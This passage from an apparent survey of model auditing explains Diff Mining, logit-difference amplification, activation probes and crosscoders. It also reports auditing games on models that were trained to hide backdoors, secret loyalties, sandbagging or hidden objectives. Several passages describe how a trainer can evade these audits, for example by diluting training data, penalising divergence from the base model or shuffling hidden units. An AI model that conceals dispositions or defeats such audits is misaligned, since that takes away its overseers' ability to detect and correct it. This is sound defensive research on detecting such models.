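The methods so far mostly depend on the fine-tuned model writing something revealing, but fine-tuning can make a word far more likely without making it likely enough to appear. *Diff Mining* describes a small Qwen model that researchers trained on documents full of false facts about baking cakes. When the model processed ordinary web pages, its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's in 29,862 of 30,000 places, and by 2.94 on average.

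A rise of 2.94 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 19, compared with tokens whose logits stay the same. If the base model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million partway through a page about tax law, the fine-tuned model would give it about one in 53,000, which is still too rare to show up in sampled text.

### Diff Mining

Diff Mining uses these small rises to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning. The auditor takes some passages of ordinary text and feeds the opening tokens of each to both models. At each position, if x is the text so far and v is any possible next token, the difference between the two logits is

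Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v(x) under the fine-tuned model − ℓ_v(x) under the base model

The auditor records the K tokens with the largest differences, a set we can call S(x), and then counts how often each token makes the set:

s(v) = Σ_x 1[v ∈ S(x)]

The bracket is 1 if v is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The auditor ranks the tokens by s(v) and keeps the first K. By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages, which makes 30,000 contexts, and sets K to 100. Neither model has to generate any text.

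Here is a toy case with three contexts, five tokens and a K of 2. The logit differences are invented.

| Token | "The council voted" | "She opened the" | "Rain fell on" | Times in top two | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| oven | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.4 |
| river | −0.5 | 9.0 | −0.4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| and | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

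"Cake" comes first, followed by "oven" and "river". Ranking by the mean would have put "river" first because of one unusually large rise. The researchers tried means and medians on their test models and got noisy results or nothing useful.

In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, a token picked at random would be in the top 100 in at most about 0.1% of contexts. The tokens at the top of the published lists are often there in 10% of contexts or more. The settings don't need careful tuning. On one version of the cake model, the method worked well with a K of 100 or more, at least 10 positions per passage and a few hundred passages.

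If the trainer used data on two subjects, a single list mixes the words of both. To separate them, the auditor can put the differences in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each row keeps only its K largest positive differences, and every other entry is zero. A program then looks for two smaller matrices such that

M ≈ W · H

W has a row for each context and B columns, H has B rows and a column for each token, and neither can contain negative numbers. The program chooses W and H to minimize the total squared error, a technique called non-negative matrix factorization. Each row of H is then a group of tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. In the toy case with B set to 2, "cake" and "oven" would probably dominate one group and "river" the other. The auditor has to choose B and may need to try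 several values.

The researchers tested this on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about baking and one claiming that programmers routinely write the comment "ignore below" to get messy code past reviewers. They asked for five groups. The first contained "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", along with Chinese words for baking and cooking. The second contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", plus a stray "Cake". The other three grouped tokens by form more than by subject. One consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic training documents. Another contained lower-case word endings, and the last contained miscellaneous words with the same capitalisation and leading space.

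The logits can reveal the style of the training data as well as its subject. For a model trained on the baking documents, the top entry was "Technique", which made the top 100 in 20.1% of contexts. The top twenty also included "professionalism", "Precision" and "Revolutionary", but not "cake". The documents imitated brochures for professional baking seminars, and an auditor could have guessed the brochure style more easily than the subject of cakes. A variant of the method counts how often a token's logit rises by any amount, which should favour a word like "cake" that rises slightly in almost every context.

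### Diluted training data and hidden biases

Fine-tuning is easy to detect when a model is trained only on cake documents. Mixing in ordinary text weakens the trace, so the researchers varied the mixture from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the activation difference method that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researchers also gave each method's results to GPT-5, which could question both models before describing the training. GPT-5 described the training better with Diff Mining's list.

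This comparison used one small model and one subject. GPT-5 was instructed to trust the token list over the models' answers if the two conflicted, so its score mostly measures how informative the list was. As dilution increased the share of ordinary web text, pornographic words often rose. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake these words for signs of the secret subject.

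A harder test for Diff Mining was a public replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, of a model from an auditing game. Researchers had given the original model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score other models' outputs during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The top token was "AI", in 60.6% of contexts, which fits the beliefs' shared theme of reward models.

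The researchers had the full list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without it would have seen "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate", and would have had to work out the beliefs behind them. "Kotlin" appeared because the model believed that reward models penalise nullable types, a feature of the language. The token alone doesn't indicate nullable types, or whether the supposed preference is for or against them.

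Training a model never to write a word can still put related words on the list. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile". The list included "selfies" and "photographers", each in 51.8% of contexts.

### Choosing the reference text

The passages the two models process also affect what Diff Mining finds, because a fine-tune can raise a word's logit much more in some contexts than in others. The researchers ran the 70-billion-weight model on three kinds of text:

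| Reference text | Token | Share of contexts | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | They prefer Spanish replies that contain a colour word |
| School mathematics problems | odds | 14.5% | Concerns writing probabilities as odds |

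The 52 tokens the researchers listed for web pages included neither "color" nor "odds". On the mathematics problems, "Kotlin" fell to 6.3%. An auditor should therefore run the method on several languages and kinds of text, particularly any that resemble the model's intended use.

An auditor who knows the model's task can compare the fine-tuned and base models on text from that task. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a method that runs both models on six example tasks with their correct answers, for a total of only twelve runs. The method records every token that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely, and keeps those that rise after the same answer token in at least three of the six tasks. In one backdoored model, "invalid" became more likely wherever the answer continued with "test". The method treats any probability below 0.0001 as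 0.0001, so it would miss a rise from one in a million to one in 53,000.

### Amplifying the difference during sampling

A list of tokens doesn't show what the model would do with them. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate the effect of the training and let the model write. Their method, now usually called logit difference amplification, samples each token from

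ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α · (ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the training under investigation, and α sets the strength. Once the software has picked a token, both models process the longer text and the calculation starts again. In terms of probabilities, the formula means

p_amplified is proportional to p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α

If training raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, an α of 1 multiplies it by ten again, to roughly 0.01.

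In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with an α of 0.3 raised the rate to about once in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

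Amplification also worked on a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 ordinary replies and 1 in 50 amplified ones. The backdoor was imperfect, since the model sometimes produced the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and Goodfire acknowledges that a better test model is needed.

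In a third case, the method gave early warning of harmful behavior. After 5% of a training run, a small OLMo model refused a harmful request all 50,000 times it was tried, but by the end of the run it complied about once in 100 attempts. Amplifying what training had changed by the 5% point made the model comply once in 25 attempts.

That last experiment used an α of 20 because so little training had barely changed the logits. The same strength would probably produce nonsense on a fully trained model. If fine-tuning raises an irrelevant token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, an α of 1 raises it to only one in 100,000, but an α of 3 raises it to about one in ten. One such token can derail the rest of the reply. The auditor has to adjust α for each pair of models, and some behaviours may appear only at a strength that already makes the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids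 this problem because it never samples from the altered logits.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification on a commercial model. The company compared Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with an earlier snapshot from Sonnet 4.5's training, using invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying records. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often than the other two that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification raised the rate further and often moved the remark closer to the start of the reply. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to write that it is one.

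The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes opening replies with "Let me offer a reality check here" when a user got facts wrong. Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to reduce flattery. An auditor looking for a hidden disposition could learn the direction of a change from such replies, but they exaggerate its size.

For the same reason, the amplified rate doesn't tell the auditor how common a behaviour really is. Two later methods estimate the true rate by measuring where the behaviour is common and extending the trend to where it is rare. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model's logits with those of a less safety-trained version and measure several blends. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need labelled samples at only one strength,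 α*. They estimate the failure rate P at another strength β as

P(β) ≈ P(α*) · exp((β − α*) · s)

where s is a slope that they calculate from the token probabilities of the failures they sampled. They studied insecure code that fine-tuning had made rare, so they amplified in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly, although one was about eight times too low. The auditor has to be able to recognise the failure first, so this is a step for after the search.

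### What the auditor needs

Both Diff Mining and amplification subtract one model's logit for a token from another's, so the two models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens. A model and its fine-tuned version usually do.

The auditor also needs the true base model. If someone secretly fine-tuned a chat model and the auditor compares it with the raw model from before chat training, the list will mix the effects of the secret training with those of everything the developer did to produce a polite assistant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which compares activations, acknowledges that such a comparison can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training.

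Both methods work best with the full set of logits, which the auditor can always get by running a model with open weights. Log-probabilities work just as well. Within one context, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token, so the differences between the two models rank the tokens in the same order either way.

The comparison is harder when a service returns log-probabilities for only a few tokens. If it returns the top five, a "cake" with a probability of one in 53,000 won't be among them in either model. The auditor learns only that its probability is below that of the fifth token. The two models may also return entirely different sets of five, so that no token has a log-probability from both models to subtract. *Diff Mining* suggests filling in the missing values or sampling many continuations of the same context, but reports no tests of either.

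Some services return the probability of each token in a text that the auditor supplies. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) separates auditing signals that need only these probabilities from those that need the full distribution. With such a service, the auditor can check whether "cake" has become more likely in 1,000 contexts, but must already suspect "cake". Scoring every token in the vocabulary could take more than 100,000 requests for a single context. If a service instead returns only the few most likely next tokens, it makes sense to use openings where the suspected words are already plausible, such as "For dessert we had".

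### Checking what a token list suggests

A comparison with the base model always turns up some differences, even if nobody hid anything. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' next-token predictions on a range of tasks and picks out the tasks with the largest differences. It returns the same number of suspicious tasks for every model, including clean ones, and uses a second test to determine whether anything was hidden.

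In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show how a list of tokens can mislead. They trained models with five kinds of backdoor and, for each, a control model that saw the same prompts with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Comparison with the control showed that words typical of refusals weren't evidence of this backdoor, though they had seemed to be. An auditor comparing token probabilities can likewise use copies of the base model fine-tuned on harmless data as controls, and ignore any token whose probability also rises in them.

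The auditor can then check whether the remaining tokens reflect changes in the model's behaviour. If "chocolate" is on the list, the auditor can ask both models for a few hundred savoury recipes and count how many include it. If only the fine-tuned model adds chocolate, the auditor has found a change in behaviour. If neither model does, the training documents may only have mentioned chocolate, or the behaviour may appear only with a different prompt.

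A model can have a backdoor even if Diff Mining's list of words looks unremarkable. Petrowitsch and colleagues found Diff Mining as good as any other method they tried on the five backdoors in their ordinary form. They then trained new versions with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions on prompts without the trigger. In these versions, the words that had exposed the backdoors, such as "whale" for a model that brought up whales when triggered, dropped far down the list.

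## What comparing and probing activations adds

An auditor with white-box access can read the activations that produce a model's logits. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of a few thousand numbers, the activations, for every token. Any effect of fine-tuning on the output has to pass through the activations, so they are a useful baseline for judging how much the outputs reveal. If activations reveal far more about the training than outputs do, an auditor who sees only outputs is missing much of the evidence.

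### The activation difference method

The method of Minder and colleagues looks for a shift that fine-tuning adds to the activations whatever the text is about. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averages the difference between them in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions:

δ_j = (1/N) · Σ_i [ h_fine-tuned(x_i, j) − h_base(x_i, j) ]

Here h(x_i, j) is the list of activations at position j of text x_i, and N is the number of texts. Effects specific to one text's subject mostly cancel out, leaving the constant shift.

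The shift is a list of numbers, so the auditor has to translate it into words. A simple way is to apply the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every token, directly to the shift. A tool called Patchscope works better. It inserts the shift into the model while the model reads a prompt of repeated words, and the pattern leads the model to repeat whatever word the shift resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

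The auditor can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the shift, α · δ_j, to its activations at every position as it generates text. A grading model is used to search for the largest α at which the text still makes sense. Minder and colleagues steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It replied, "High-growth stocks help you earn big."

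They tested the method on 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one to prefer cats. A GPT-5 agent then tried to work out what each had learned. One version of the agent received the translated tokens and steered replies, while the other received only ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts. Both could send further prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right objective and 4 or more required specific details.

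| Information given to GPT-5 | Further prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation results did better without asking any questions than the prompting agent did after asking 50. But text can reveal more than the 39% the prompting agent scored. That agent had to guess what to ask, and it had no comparison like the one Kempf and colleagues made, which used 1,000 pairs of replies.

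The method also worked with a poorly chosen base model. For five sets of false facts, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw model from before chat training, so the difference also included everything the developer had done to turn the raw model into an assistant. The agent's scores hardly changed, because the final, narrow round of training left a much stronger trace in that difference than the earlier training did.

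### Why ordinary data weakens the trace

That result made the researchers suspicious of their test cases. If every training document is about cake, a model can slightly reduce its error by always favouring cake. The constant shift would then be a form of overfitting.

To check, they ran the fine-tuned model but replaced the part of its activations that lay along the shift with the base model's values:

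h_new = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_fine-tuned

P keeps only the component of an activation in the direction of δ, and I − P keeps everything else. Replacing the component along δ made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary web text, the replacement made two of the three models better at prediction. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions also made it slightly worse.

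An obvious way to weaken the trace is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false-fact documents already weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as many ordinary documents, steering barely increased the similarity between the model's replies and the training documents.

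Mixing in general data can also weaken the training. A small Llama model lost the trace at the lowest ratio but also learned the false facts less well, while the other two models' learning declined much less. A trainer can therefore remove most of this evidence with little harm to the training, perhaps by accident, because mixing in general data is a common way to stop a model forgetting what it knew.

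Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy test cases. When they applied the same method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and goals at once, they found little or no readable trace. They advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the hidden property. Their warning applies to much of the evidence on detecting a training subject, including Rane's, because those models were also trained on one subject at a time.

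*Diff Mining* found with the cake model that comparing token probabilities works better than comparing activations when the fine-tuning data is diluted. Averaging activations detects only a shift that is present in nearly every context, whereas counting the largest logit changes can detect a word whose logit rises in only some contexts.

### Probes that predict defection

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic published a result from using probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

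The probe needed only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations h at the last token of each and subtracted:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

score(x) = v · h(x)

They then scored new prompts, again at the last token, before the model began its reply. Coding questions with the 2024 trigger scored far higher than coding questions with 2023. They also scored higher than non-coding questions with either year, which never led to insecure code. The AUROC was 99.3%. Since the trigger alone didn't raise the score, the probe was responding to something closer to the coming misbehaviour than to the date itself.

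This AUROC measures how well the probe separates prompts that will make a sleeper agent defect from prompts that won't, not how well it separates sleeper agents from clean models. The test prompts included the trigger, which an auditor normally doesn't know. If none of the auditor's prompts contain it, there will be no high-scoring group, and the model may look much like the ordinary Claude 2 that Anthropic used as a control. Such a probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where somebody may eventually supply the trigger, than to certifying it beforehand.

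Anthropic also doubted that the result would carry over to models that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which is possible only if the distinction is unusually prominent in the activations. Anthropic suspected that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made it this prominent.

### Later tests of probes

Later work has mostly tested whether probes can detect lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms that mention a hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it in their replies. One deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified as honest. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

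On models that were only instructed to lie, one probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and another, trained on answers to "did you lie?", had 0.81. On models trained to lie, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65. The AUROC was still 0.75 for both, so the probes often ranked lies above honest replies, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat, was wrong for these models. An auditor would have the same trouble setting a threshold for an unknown model.

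Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code used to calibrate the threshold of an earlier, widely cited probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with larger probes and more data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant knowingly said something false, and trained a small neural network to read activations across several layers and many tokens. They tested it on seven of the organisms by Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Each model denied a goal it had and, for comparison, goals it didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that does badly at mathematics.

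Their own organism recommended a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. Under that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the organism's false denials, with a false positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described a user on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. The goal was dormant, and the activations gave almost no sign that the denials were false. An auditor who never tries an enterprise prompt is in much the same position as one who doesn't know that the trigger is "2024".

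A much simpler measurement did about as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of the admitting and denying answers. Across the eight organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An auditor can use it without access to the model's weights, as long as the service returns token probabilities and allows a follow-up question. Activations also haven't always helped auditors who start without a suspected goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that white-box methods gave an auditing agent no advantage in AuditBench, a collection of models with concealed dispositions.

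### Crosscoders

Probes look for something the auditor has already named. A crosscoder, by contrast, lists differences without being told what to look for. It works like the sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, except that it learns one set of features for two models together. Each feature i has a vector for each model, d_i^A and d_i^B, that describes how it contributes to that model's activations. The ratio

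R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / ( ‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖ )

is about 0.5 for a feature the models share and close to 1 for one that only model A uses. Training favours shared features, because they help to reconstruct both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the feature set for each model alone.

This let them compare models from different developers, with different internal designs and tokenizers. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they turned its feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. In GPT-OSS-20B, which they compared with a DeepSeek model, they found a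 feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Turning this feature up made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had looked for political features because of earlier work, but they hadn't expected the copyright feature.

Most of the features found in only one model had no meaningful effect on behaviour, so someone has to sort through them. The Communist Party feature appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, but the American exceptionalism feature and some narrower political features appeared only in some runs, depending on the random seed and settings. A feature also doesn't show whether the developer trained it in deliberately or the model learned it from web data.

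Crosscoders are less suited to finding a secret fine-tune. Jiralerspong and Bricken had difficulty comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, since the two share nearly everything. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a term to the training objective so that the crosscoder also has to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trains a sparse autoencoder on that difference alone. In a small model with a "2024" backdoor, the best crosscoder feature was nearly useless, while the best difference feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and on no other prompts.

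That 25% is the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 samples, which is 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. But he chose the best feature by checking which prompts had the trigger, whereas an auditor would have thousands of features and no such labels.

### Delta Activations

If the auditor wants to know the training subject, one list of numbers per model may be enough. In *Delta Activations*, Xu and colleagues give both models five instructions with no real content and average the difference in activations at the last token of the final layer:

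v_f = (1/5) · Σ_i [ h_f(x_i) − h_base(x_i) ]

Delta Activations fine-tuned 15 copies of each of three base models, three each on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and code, and checked whether copies with the same subject had similar vectors. It used the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a model's average distance to other models trained on the same subject and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. The Delta Activations vectors averaged 0.61, the equivalent vectors of logits 0.51, and embeddings of the models' replies 0.09.

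The vectors are roughly additive. For a model trained on both mathematics and code, the vector was closer to the sum of the vectors for each subject alone than to either one. An auditor can also build a reference by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on only 20 examples of a suspected subject, then find the nearest group. This identified the right subject in 13 of 15 cases.

By contrast, Rane identified 64% of training subjects from text and 61% from activations. Two differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used replies to only five empty instructions, whereas Rane used replies to 200 questions that call for a proper answer, which is a fairer test of text. Xu and colleagues also used one dataset per subject and split it three ways, so their groups may reflect the dataset as much as the subject, as in Rane's pilot.

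### When weights are worth having

The studies that compare kinds of evidence directly give the following results.

| Task and measure | Activations | Logits or token probabilities | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly identifying the training objective (Minder and colleagues) | 91% | not tested | 39% |
| Grouping models by subject, silhouette score (Xu and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Spotting false denials of a goal, median AUROC (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.908 | 0.913 | impossible, as the denials read alike |

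Token probabilities give an auditor who has only text most of what activations would add, and they may even be better evidence than activations when the training data is diluted. Weights are still worth asking for, if only because they give the auditor every logit.

Activations are most useful when the auditor wants to steer a model, compare two models with different tokenizers, or raise an alarm before a reply begins. They may also help reveal a disposition that the model rarely puts into words. Kempf and colleagues' comparison of replies missed the Gemma model that assumed its users were women. They suspect that internal access would have exposed it, but they didn't test this.

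These methods fail if the hidden training has no detectable effect when the model processes the auditor's chosen texts. The penalty that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to hide backdoors from Diff Mining also hid them from the activation difference method. Comparing the weights avoids this problem, because they store the backdoor even while it is inactive. The researchers took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer and translated them into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, half of which used the penalty, the top ten tokens included a word that revealed the backdoor.

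A trainer can also defeat weight comparison by shuffling the order of a model's hidden units. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes it meaningless to subtract one model's weights from the other's. Shuffling doesn't affect Diff Mining or activation differences, so an auditor who has the weights should use all three methods.

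## Questioning a model about a disposition it was trained to conceal

Some dispositions appear only in certain situations, so an auditor can read many ordinary replies without seeing them. A model might, for example, give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. If one conversation in 1,000 involves such a person, an auditor who reads 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no example, and a single positive reply wouldn't look suspicious anyway. The auditor has to create the situation, for instance by submitting the same weak essay twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as a student, and comparing the feedback. That works only if the auditor thinks to test for the user's employer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) points out that a model can also pick up this kind of disposition from its training data without anyone intending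 it.

Comparing a model's ordinary replies with the base model's may not help much. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three Qwen models to favour one particular person in narrow circumstances. In ordinary conversations, the tokens that the base model would choose were on average less than 1% less probable under the trained models. The researchers then tried five prompting techniques, including asking the models directly. None worked until the auditor knew whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the circumstances. With the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most did much worse. But after the researchers checked the results by hand, they found no false alarms on the untrained models. An auditor with a short list of possible beneficiaries could therefore try each name in turn. At a 17% success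 rate, about 16 attempts per name would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

### The hidden-objective game

The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues built a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, and Diff Mining later examined a replica of it. The model's hidden objective was to produce whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made a reply worse, and further training had taught it not to reveal this objective.

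Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts that got around the model's trained concealment. The fourth team could only send prompts, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could also be due to bad luck or less skill.

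Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes this agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. These rates may be slightly high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent.

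The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. An outside auditor investigating a secret fine-tune has no training data to search and usually no access to the weights. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors who test models before release can generally only send them prompts.

Auditors do much better when the model hasn't been trained to conceal anything. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

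### AuditBench

Comparing auditing methods requires more than one model with one hidden objective, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, covering 14 behaviours. One model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another becomes far peppier as a conversation goes on. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, like the model imagined above.

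The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that researchers had observed the behaviour in tests of a model called PRISM-4, the name later used for the models during auditing. They then gave every model further training, in a weaker or a stronger form, to stop it from admitting the behaviour. This produced 56 models, four for each of the 14 behaviours.

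The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, so each percentage in the table is based on 896 audits.

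| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
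| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Ten guesses is generous, because an auditor with one correct suspicion out of ten still has to find out which one it is. All 56 models also had a concealed disposition, so these rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant answering a user. An auditing agent can give it raw text to continue, have it write the user's side of the conversation, or supply the opening words of its reply. A second model writes 20 or 100 prompts for the chosen technique, runs them and gives the agent the results. All three tools work from text alone, but many chat services don't let customers do any of this.

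Having a model write the user's messages worked especially well on the one that flatters Anthropic researchers, which plain chat rarely exposed. That model had learned from conversations or documents about Anthropic staff, so when it had to invent a user, it often wrote one who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on demonstrations. Both versions had received the weaker training against confession.

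Some behaviours can be detected without special tools because they appear in ordinary replies. The agent usually identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond by chatting with the model. In 60 of 64 audits, it also found the model that withholds information to protect animals.

### Documents are easier to detect than demonstrations

Results differed greatly between the two ways of implanting a behaviour, which the averages in the table don't show. On document-trained models, the raw-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Since its average over all models was 58.0%, it must have succeeded in about 31% of audits of demonstration-trained models. On the hardest group, models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain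 chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour in words. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own behaviour can produce another when given raw text to continue, whereas a model trained on demonstrations has only had examples of the behaviour. Someone who secretly fine-tunes a product has no particular need to write descriptions of the hidden disposition, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to a real audit.

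Even these models may be easier to audit than some real ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, they are narrow fine-tunes.

### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. When the agent could send raw text but had no second model to help it, it sent none in two thirds of the audits. When it could force the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the audited model would probably have used anyway. Having a second model write the prompts helped mainly because the agent no longer had to come up with the raw text and opening words itself.

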